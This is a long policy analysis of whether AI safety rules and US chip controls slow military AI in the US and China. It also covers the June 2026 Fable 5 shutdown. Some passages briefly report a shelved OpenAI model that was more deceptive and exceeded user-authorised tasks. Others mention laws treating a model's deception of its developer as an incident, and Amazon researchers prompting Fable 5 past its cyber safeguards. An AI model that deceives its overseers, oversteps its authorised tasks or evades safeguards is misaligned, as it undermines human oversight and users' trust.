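China's campaign against its technology companies from 2020 to 2022 was much harsher than the AI rules. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock-market launch of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate. They fined Alibaba $2.8 billion in April 2021. That July they removed Didi's app from Chinese app stores, days after the company listed in New York. They also banned most for-profit tutoring in school subjects and limited children's online gaming to three hours a week. Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value.

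Lasting damage to AI from the crackdown is hard to find. Alibaba paid the largest fine, yet it released its first Qwen models in 2023, and Qwen became one of the world's most widely used families of open models. DeepSeek did not exist during the crackdown. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it with money from his hedge fund, so he did not depend on the venture capitalists the crackdown had scared away.

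Chinese firms had no equivalent of ChatGPT when OpenAI released it in November 2022, and the crackdown may be one of the reasons. But American chip controls had begun the month before, and in December China abandoned the strict Covid policy that had disrupted its economy all year. The three changes came so close together that a simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects.

The crackdown was also selective, falling mainly on finance, e-commerce, tutoring and games while the government went on subsidising chips and AI. The crackdown may even have pushed engineers and investors towards technologies that the PLA wanted. An American rule that slowed AI itself would be a different sort of constraint.

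No public data show how the crackdown affected the Chinese military. CSET's contract records start in 2023, after the crackdown had ended, and they cannot include start-ups that it prevented from forming. CNAS (2026) assessed China's seven leading AI developers and found that their systems could already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations. Three of the seven, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, had been subject to both the crackdown and the filing rules. So neither policy kept Chinese firms from building models with military uses, though either might have delayed them.

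### Chip controls as a test of the spin-on thesis

American chip controls apply the spin-on thesis to China. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. The department said China used advanced computing to speed up military planning and improve autonomous military systems. The controls on AI chips covered the whole country because officials thought military-civil fusion made it too hard to keep civilian chips out of military hands.

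The rule restricted a chip only if it exceeded limits on both computing speed and the rate at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reduced the data rate of its A100 from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result in China as the A800. It made a similar version of its newer H100, called the H800. In October 2023 the department restricted these chips too by dropping the data-rate test, but Chinese companies had already been buying them for about a year. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model on which it built R1.

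Graylin and Rosenwasser think the chip controls failed, because the gap between Chinese and American AI narrowed while the controls were in force. They also cite OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, where Chinese open models' share of traffic rose from less than 2% in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. Those figures are poor evidence about capability, since many customers choose a model for its price. The narrowing gap is better evidence, but Chinese firms might have caught up sooner with unlimited chips, and distillation may have made up for some of the chips they lacked.

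Chinese developers have said that the chip controls hurt them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had postponed a model after failing to train it on chips from Huawei, China's main alternative to Nvidia. These accounts suggest that the controls have delayed civilian AI, but nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese weapon or command system was late or worse as a result.

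Zhipu is a difficult case for supporters of the controls. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, so American suppliers need a licence to sell to it. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which its American maker had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) cites this finding in a joint report with the Select Committee on China, and attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities taken from American models. If that is right, the PLA could have a strong model despite limits on chips.

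### Does the PLA need Nvidia?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued that the controls did not hold back China's military. He said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of security concerns, and that China didn't need them for its military buildup. Huang had a large financial interest in selling to China, but part of his argument is plausible. An army has good reason to distrust hardware from its main rival, and many PLA requests specify domestic technology.

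McFaul and Bresnick replied by citing the PLA's own requests. In July 2024 a PLA unit sought ten million core-hours of supercomputer time from a supplier that could provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. In May 2025 a military laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which the controls cover, for research that also used DeepSeek and Qwen models. Two months later another request was for a server with Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. McFaul and Bresnick count hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, though they cannot tell how many chips the PLA received.

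Patents suggest that some Chinese military researchers did get advanced Nvidia chips. The technology site The Decoder, summarising a Reuters review of PLA records, reports that 35 patent filings referred to Nvidia's A100.

The requests refute the claim that the PLA has no interest in American chips, but they are weaker evidence that it needs them. Sixteen H100s fill two ordinary servers, enough to run a medium-sized model but far too few to train a frontier one. A military that wants so few can probably buy them from smugglers or use slower chips instead.

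McFaul and Bresnick have a stronger argument. Civilian laboratories train China's best models, DeepSeek trained its models on American-designed chips, and the PLA wants to use those models. Controls that slow the laboratories should therefore eventually slow the PLA, even if the PLA itself uses no Nvidia chips. Huang's claim concerns only the military's own hardware, so it doesn't rebut this argument. But the argument assumes that a better model would make a noticeable difference to the PLA, which can't be established from the procurement records.

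### Smuggling, rented chips and Huawei

Many controlled chips have reached China anyway, though the number is very uncertain. CNAS researchers estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In April 2026, the House Select Committee on China announced the findings of an inquiry into the legal and illegal routes by which China obtains chips and models (*Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling*, 2026). In September, CSET researchers said large-scale smuggling was undermining the rules and examined whether technology that reports a chip's location could help officials enforce them.

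Chinese companies have also used chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. For years the controls did little to stop this.

Huawei chips are a legal substitute, but they are in limited supply. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. That is too few for all of China's AI companies, but the PLA may need only a small share. Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company that won one of the largest PLA contracts for DeepSeek tools, builds its systems mainly on Huawei processors. Cheung and Lau found that PLA researchers praised DeepSeek for running well on less advanced Chinese chips.

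The chip controls probably affect the PLA more by restricting civilian laboratories than by restricting its own purchases, because the laboratories need far more chips. The harm would show up slowly, in the quality of the models the PLA could download.

### Policy reversals, 2025–2026

American policy has changed direction several times. In April 2025 the government required licences for the H20, which effectively stopped its sale to China, and in July it promised to grant them. In December the Trump administration opened the way for exports of the H200, a much stronger chip. Kessler later pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

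China then discouraged its own laboratories from buying the H200, although it was better than any Chinese chip available to them. Graylin and Rosenwasser see this as a sign that Beijing is not in an all-out race, because a government that wanted the best models above all else would take the better chip. Beijing may also have accepted slower progress for a few years to build a chip industry that Washington could not cut off. Either way, the Chinese government constrained its own civilian AI and apparently considered any military disadvantage acceptable.

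Washington tightened the rules again in November 2026. Huang resigned on 12 November amid a scandal involving Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and Nvidia customer. Four days later the Commerce Department announced a rule against renting chips abroad. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule restricts sales to outside data centres in countries under American arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries. A *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) lists the five as Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil.

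News outlets disagreed about when the rule would take effect. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) says it took effect on 19 November, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports a 90-day delay.

Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China that same week, even though it had permission. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent nevertheless thought older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions.

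The controls have changed so many times that they are a poor experiment. Chinese laboratories have trained their models on a mixture of chips bought before the controls, weaker chips bought legally, smuggled chips, rented chips and Huawei chips. Researchers cannot compare China under strict controls with China under none, because it was somewhere in between for most of the period.

### The consistency problem

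Supporters of chip controls expect that having fewer chips will slow Chinese laboratories and weaken their models, leaving the PLA with less to adopt. The case against a long pause on AI training in the United States follows almost the same reasoning. Expecting chip controls to weaken China's military is therefore somewhat at odds with thinking that heavy limits on American AI would barely affect the Pentagon.

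Prominent people on both sides seem to accept only half of this. Amodei wants a slowdown at home and tighter chip controls on China. The Trump administration rejected a slowdown because it feared losing the US lead over China, but it opened the way for Nvidia to sell China a better chip.

Neither position has to be contradictory, because constraints differ in size. Suppose that, in either country, half of any delay to civilian AI reaches the armed forces. Chip controls that set Chinese laboratories back twelve months would then set the PLA back six, while a one-month safety test would delay the Pentagon by about two weeks. A supporter of chip controls can easily accept the test. But a twelve-month American pause would delay the Pentagon by six months, and the supporter would have to explain why that was acceptable.

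Chen, citing Reuters, reports that Amodei wanted democratic countries to slow AI development only as far as they could while American companies kept their lead. That would protect American forces' position relative to China's, though American forces would still get new models later than they would without a slowdown.

People who oppose both chip controls and domestic rules can answer that China has ways around the controls. If Chinese firms can smuggle chips, rent them or buy them from Huawei, the controls may do little harm to China while costing American companies sales. An American company that obeyed a pause at home would have no similar way around it. This distinction is reasonable, but it depends on the controls being easy to evade, and DeepSeek's complaints suggest that they are not.

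Chip controls also differ from safety laws in that a safety law can exempt the Pentagon, while the controls deliberately make no exception for the PLA. Someone could therefore expect the controls to hurt China's military and still think that American rules on releasing models would do little harm to the US military. That reasoning does not extend to limits on training.

A delay in civilian AI may also affect the two countries' militaries to different degrees. PLA units ask for prototypes within months, while the Pentagon has long queues for accreditation, so China's military would be more sensitive to a delay. But American forces have already used a frontier model in a war, and there is no public evidence that Chinese forces have. Andrew Lohn of CSET argues that winning the AI race guarantees no military benefit unless a country has worked out how to turn better AI into victory.

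CSET researchers have been cautious about how much the United States can achieve. McFaul, who supports the chip controls, said in CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* that the range of technology the PLA was buying pointed to America's "limited ability" to constrain the PLA's modernisation. The controls may still be worth having even if their effect is limited. By the same reasoning, a supporter of domestic AI rules could accept a limited loss of US military capability if the rules improved safety enough.

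Export controls can also restrict access to AI at home. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, because someone might have found a way around their cyber safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality quickly enough, so it withdrew both models from everyone, Americans included. The department later reversed the order. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that such a ban would also shut out many of the engineers who build American models, since up to 70% of the technical staff at leading laboratories were born abroad.

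## How much safety rules slow frontier AI

Opponents of AI rules usually assume that the rules slow civilian AI. This is the easiest step of their argument to check, because laws are public and firms announce their releases. By December 2026, the European Union, California and New York had laws requiring frontier developers to publish documents and report accidents, but none required permission before releasing a model. Some bills before Congress would require permission, and one would also let officials limit how fast models improve.

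### The laws so far

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", so a company that sells the same image-recognition system to an army and a railway must still follow the Act for the railway. The exemption also does not remove the duties of general-purpose model developers, which is why Cheverton expected some costs to reach the military through the market.

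The EU AI Act sets no limit on the size of a training run. Its heaviest duties fall on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. They must notify the European Commission, test for serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and it can have a dangerous model withdrawn after release.

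California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on it by the time they release it. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law has no general defence exemption, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

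New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report incidents. *A view from DC*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists penalties of $1 million and $3 million in the state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws also count it as an incident when a model deceives its developer to get around controls.

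California's legislature had earlier passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047 of 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill would have required a safety protocol before training began, a way to shut the model down, and safeguards that outside auditors had checked before release. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

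Federal policy changed quickly in 2026. In the spring, the White House told Congress not to create any new body to regulate AI. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that, as Roll Call reported, set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. In August, Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that the administration was working with companies on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers had criticised its "ad-hoc" approach. The model reviews the government announced that month exclude open models, so they don't delay models such as DeepSeek's and Qwen, but they may delay models from American firms that keep their weights secret.

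In practice the reviews seem to have become less voluntary. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. It also reports that the White House's superintelligence task force, the "SI Force", has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. American developers may therefore face longer waits than the statutes alone would require.

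### The bills before Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill on 4 June that would have overridden some state laws, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from Obernolte's office, shows that the draft used the same deadlines for incident reports as California. The FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July. Its requirements rise with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

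*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes the size tiers in the July version of the bill. Any developer that trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations would have to produce transparency and incident reports. A "large" developer, with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also need a published safety framework and an annual independent audit. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) says the Commerce Department would license private organisations to verify the work of the very largest developers. Companies could redact their public reports to protect national security, which would let them leave out military work. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

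Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system in which every advanced model needs approval before release.

Two Democrats and one Republican proposed the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. The later discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. It would also make developers liable for unintended things their models do to third parties. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier development.

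| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main requirement | Can officials hold back a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Testing, documents, incident reports | Yes, but only after release |
| SB 53 | In force | Public safety plan, incident reports | No |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | No |
| June executive order | In force | Voluntary review | Not under the order itself |
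| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | Reports and outside audits | Yes, if dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | Licence before release | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government tests and safety standards | Yes, and they can limit growth |

None of these bills will slow frontier AI development soon. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the emergency power would start almost at once. Even if Congress passed the act in January 2027, its main rules would not apply until the summer of 2028.

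### The cost of paperwork

Official estimates of compliance costs mostly concern ordinary AI products. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated in its impact assessment what the rules would add to the cost of a €170,000 "high-risk" system, such as software that sorts job applicants. Compliance would add about €6,000 to €7,000 and an outside check another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5 to 9% of the system's price. For a billion-dollar training run, compliance should cost far less than the $50 million to $90 million those percentages imply, because a model that costs ten times as much doesn't need ten times as many documents.

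Suppose a frontier developer employs 30 people on compliance at $400,000 each and pays outside auditors $8 million a year, for a total of $20 million a year. The smallest company in the FRONTIER Act's "large" tier would spend about $333 million a year on AI development, and compliance would equal 6% of that. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research in 2024, and $20 million is 0.4% of that.

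The staffing figures are guesses, but reporting duties would take a large share of a leading firm's budget only if those figures were too low by a factor of ten or more. The share should also shrink as budgets grow. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016.

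Staff time may be scarcer than money. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in the month before it launched the model, it moved people from several teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. Their previous work presumably slowed down. But Anthropic chose to do this, and no statute required that many people. A law that mostly requires work firms already do adds only paperwork and legal risk.

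The legal risk is harder to estimate. The July version of the FRONTIER Act allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a single violation that lasted three months could cost about $90 million. Vague terms add to the risk, because a cautious company may delay a release while its lawyers decide what the law means. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) cites the example of a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it.

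### Approval and limits on growth

How long a company waits for approval depends on how many reviews the agency can do. Under one proposed framework, CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block it, and developers could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that such a check has real force only if CAISI has enough staff and tools to keep up. For developers, though, the deadline limits the delay. A licensing system without a deadline could leave models waiting for months if the agency were short of staff.

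A delay before public release doesn't have to slow research. The developer can train its next model while officials test the finished one, and its staff can use the unreleased model in the meantime. If every model is released a month late, customers stay a month behind where they would have been, but the gap doesn't grow. A delay can slow research if the company needs sales from one model to pay for the next.

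Tests before internal use could do more harm. AI laboratories use their newest models to write code and run experiments, so holding a model back from its own developers may delay its successor. If a company produces a new generation every six months and a one-month test holds up all work on the next, each generation takes seven months, and the company completes five in three years instead of six. This is a worst case, since much of the work could continue with the older model. Still, the SAFE AI Act's tests could slow development even if they took no longer than the MONITOR Act's.

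A limit on growth could slow AI far more than either, or not at all. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four to five times a year. At 4.5 times a year, a tenfold increase takes about a year and a half. If CAISI allowed training runs only to double each year, the same increase would take 3.3 years. Better algorithms would make up some of the difference, unless the rule limited capabilities directly. A limit of sixfold growth a year would slow nobody. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI choose the number, so the bill alone doesn't determine how much the limit would slow AI.

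OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, before the political mood changed, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. That suggests its leaders thought the company could tolerate some wait for approval. But licensing can also benefit a leading company by keeping smaller competitors out, so OpenAI's support is weak evidence that the burden on the industry would be light.

### What other regulations did to innovation

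Economists have measured how several older rules affected innovation, mostly among companies much smaller than the frontier developers. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2021), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, studied French labour law, which places many extra duties on companies once they have 50 employees. The share of firms that patent generally rises with company size, but it dropped sharply just below 50 employees. Patenting by firms just under the threshold also responded less to rising demand for their products, apparently because growing would have brought them under the rules.

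They then fitted a model of the whole economy to these data and estimated that the regulations reduced innovation by 5.4%. The regulations acted like a tax of about 2.5% on profits and discouraged small improvements more than radical inventions, perhaps because a company that expects a breakthrough will accept the cost of growing past 50 employees.

Little of this applies to OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, which are far above every size threshold in the AI laws, so they have no reason to stay small. It applies better to a start-up that might keep its training runs just under 10²⁶ operations, or its revenue just under $500 million, to avoid extra duties. Over time that could leave the armed forces with fewer suppliers. If the finding on radical inventions holds for AI, it is mildly reassuring about the most advanced models.

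The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, seems to have had much larger effects. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the rate at which new ones appeared. Their conclusion relies heavily on timing, so other changes in the store during the same months could explain some of the fall.

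*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compares investments in young European technology companies with investments in American ones before and after GDPR took effect. The number of European deals fell by 17.6% relative to American ones, and the average amount per deal fell by 39.6%. These are short-run figures, and some investors may only have been waiting to see how regulators would apply the law.

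GDPR is also an imperfect guide to AI safety rules because it restricted the personal data that apps depended on, while a duty to publish a safety plan does not take away chips, data or engineers. An app developer with three employees may give up rather than hire a lawyer, whereas a frontier company already has hundreds of people working on law and policy.

Large companies may even gain from a rule that burdens everyone. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) found that in the week after GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and the market for these services became 17% more concentrated. If AI rules had a similar effect, the leading models would keep improving, but the Pentagon would have fewer alternatives to them.

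Medical device approval is a closer comparison for approving AI models before release. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first company to seek American approval for a new type of device waited 7.2 months (34%) longer than the companies that followed. Approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, but they fell once regulators had published clear guidelines. If AI licensing worked the same way, the company with the most advanced model would wait longest, and its followers would catch up a little. Agreeing on clear tests before the model was ready would shorten the wait.

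An AI evaluator would probably need weeks where a medical regulator needs months, because testing a model is much quicker than following patients. Stern's percentage may therefore be more useful here than the delay in months. If an ordinary review took 30 days, a 34% delay for going first would add about ten days.

### OpenAI shelves a model

OpenAI has said that stricter safety requirements are slowing its releases. It planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had shelved the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the *Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra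 in mid-November.

Customers therefore waited two to six weeks longer for a new model, depending on when in October the first one would have come out. The loss may have been smaller if OpenAI had always meant to release GPT-6.2 in November, because customers then missed only a few weeks of an intermediate version. Fixing the problem may also have taken researchers away from other work, which would make the loss larger.

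OpenAI was applying its own standards, so a law requiring similar tests would probably have added little to this delay. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions would also have been a poor product for a company or an army, so some of the time went into making the next model more useful to both.

### The June 2026 shutdown

The government has caused one well-documented interruption to frontier AI in the United States, and it did so without a safety statute. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work.

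Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Bessent about this, and that the government acted after a scramble of about 24 hours. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received the order to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees.

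To comply, Anthropic turned both models off for all customers, as ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) also reported. Anthropic's other models stayed available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), so most customers could go back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic now also sends Opus 4.8 the requests that Fable 5's safeguards block.

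On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, but Anthropic's remaining Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad, had to wait. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and according to Anthropic, Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Rasser counts 18 days without the models. If a frontier model has six months before a better one replaces it, Fable 5 was unavailable for about a tenth of its useful life.

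Anthropic argues that the danger was slight. In its tests, less capable models such as Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also reproduce the one exploit demonstrated in the Amazon report. Anthropic had an incentive to play down the problem, but CAISI also tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If a Chinese model could do the same work, keeping foreigners away from Fable 5 did little to keep that capability from them.

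The order left the product slightly less useful to software developers even after they regained access. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

Customers went without the new models for 18 days, but there is no public evidence that the shutdown delayed Anthropic's next model. If the ban on foreign staff had lasted, it could have delayed that model, but an ordinary rule on public release would not cause such a delay.

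An earlier shutdown suggests that users adapt quickly. Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in April 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more Italians began using tools that get around internet blocks. Programmers relied on AI much less in 2023 than they do now, so a long shutdown would probably hurt more today. But Anthropic's customers could switch to its older models or to a competitor without having to get around a block.

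The government relied on export law, and its authority to do so is uncertain. Rasser, citing a *Harvard Law Review* analysis, notes that the software never leaves the country when a foreigner queries a model on an American server. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded any power Congress had granted. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation and advised AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. Rasser adds that an observer could suspect retaliation, given the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, but his own case does not depend on it.

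Anthropic said that if the government applied the same standard to every company, new releases would essentially stop. That reasoning is sound if the standard was to withdraw a model whenever someone finds one narrow way around its safeguards, because Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently make a model that resists every such attempt. A licensing agency that used this standard would slow the industry drastically, but an agency that looked for serious new dangers might seldom refuse a model.

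Anthropic and Rasser both want Congress to replace emergency orders with a statutory process. Rasser proposes a permanent agency that would review the security of AI models and have remedies short of a total shutdown. Such an agency might delay more models than occasional emergency orders do. But companies could plan for a 30-day review by submitting a model a month before they meant to sell it, and their customers would be less likely to lose a tool they already used.

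## Whether a civilian delay reaches the armed forces

If a safety rule delays a frontier model by six weeks, the armed forces lose something only if they would have used the model in those weeks. Much military AI does not use frontier models. When it does, the loss depends on whether the Pentagon prepares the model for use before, during or after its public release.

### Which military AI uses frontier models

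No public inventory shows how much of the Pentagon's AI runs on frontier models. Civilian agencies must publish lists of their AI uses, but the Pentagon does not have to list individual uses. In 2022, the Government Accountability Office reported that the Pentagon had counted at least 685 AI projects, and that the count was incomplete, partly because it left out classified work. The count predates ChatGPT, so the armed forces already had hundreds of AI projects before general-purpose language models became popular.

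Drone guidance and image recognition mostly use small, specialised models. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) gives practical reasons for this for drones. A drone has to navigate, which takes different skills from writing or analysis. It can't wait for an answer from a distant data centre, and any computer it carries has to be small and light. The Navy's Aegis missile defence system also uses older kinds of machine learning, trained for a narrow job. A pause on training frontier models would have little effect on such systems, except where engineers use frontier models to write the software.

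Cyber operations depend much more on having the most advanced models, because a slightly better model may find a flaw that the previous one missed. The National Security Agency (NSA) was looking for holes in the Pentagon's own systems and, in the summer of 2026, testing whether Anthropic's Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it*.

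Intelligence analysts and planners use frontier models too. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) lists seven lead projects. At least three seem to need general-purpose models: AI agents for battle management and campaign planning, agents for office work, and the GenAI.mil portal. Another, on new ways of fighting with AI, could use small models as well as large ones.

Most people who use frontier models at the Pentagon probably use them for office work. The Pentagon's AI portal, GenAI.mil, had 80,000 users at its launch in December 2025 and 1.5 million daily users by June (Constantin 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). In September it had more than 2 million users in one week and about half a million "power users" (Harper 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). The Pentagon has about three million military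 and civilian staff, so roughly two-thirds of them used the portal that week. But these figures don't measure results, and they count a clerk who asks for a shorter email the same as an officer who plans a campaign.

Government users can also run into civilian safeguards if they buy the civilian product. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix the problem. The Pentagon had a separate version, Claude Gov, which could record risk scores but could not block requests. A separate version like this works as a small exemption for defence, although no law requires it.

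### The ratio of military to civilian gain

Hickey, who works at OpenAI, proposed thinking of how much civilian progress reaches the armed forces as a conversion rate. If civilian capability rises by *x* percent and military capability rises by *y* percent as a result, the rate is *y/x*. A model that makes civilian analysts 10% more productive and military analysts 4% more productive has a rate of 0.4. A rate near 1 means that almost all of the civilian gain carries over.

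In July 2024 Hickey judged the ratio to be low for three reasons. Models were not reliable enough for many military settings, so a small improvement in a civilian product made little difference. The armed forces also had to test models and train people in new ways of working. Finally, products designed for the military are easier for it to use, but AI companies earned their money from civilian customers. The chipmaker Fairchild, by contrast, had once received up to 95% of its revenue from the military or NASA.

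The ratio has probably risen since then. GenAI.mil did not exist in 2024, and Steckler's figures suggest that Claude made the Maven targeting system much faster. Nobody has published a comparable civilian figure, so these gains aren't enough to calculate the ratio.

Hickey wanted to know whether rival states could tell civilian AI from military AI, and did not design the ratio to measure the harm done by regulation. The ratio also varies by task. It may be close to 1 for summarising documents and close to zero for steering a drone, so an average of the two would be inaccurate for both.

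The ratio measures the size of a gain but not its timing, so estimating the effect of a delay also requires the length of the delay. If the analysts whose productivity would have risen by 4% get the model six weeks late, they lose 4% of six weeks' work, or about half a percent of a year's. That is a small loss for people who write reports, but it could be serious for people who defend networks, because an intruder may find a flaw in those six weeks.

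### How long adoption takes

*Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Claude was the first frontier model on the government's classified networks. It arrived through Palantir and Amazon in November 2024. Anthropic had released those models to the public between March and June, so the lag was about five to eight months. A court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) confirms that the Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024.

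The Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A supplier does not have to repeat the vetting for each new model, but cloud providers and the Pentagon test every new Claude model before approving it for operations, because a new model replaces the old one entirely.

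In the January 2026 strategy, Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". He told its chief digital and AI office to arrange with suppliers to get the latest models to users within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. Defense One (2026) observed that the 2023 strategy had also stressed rapid adoption of commercial frontier models, though with fewer specific steps.

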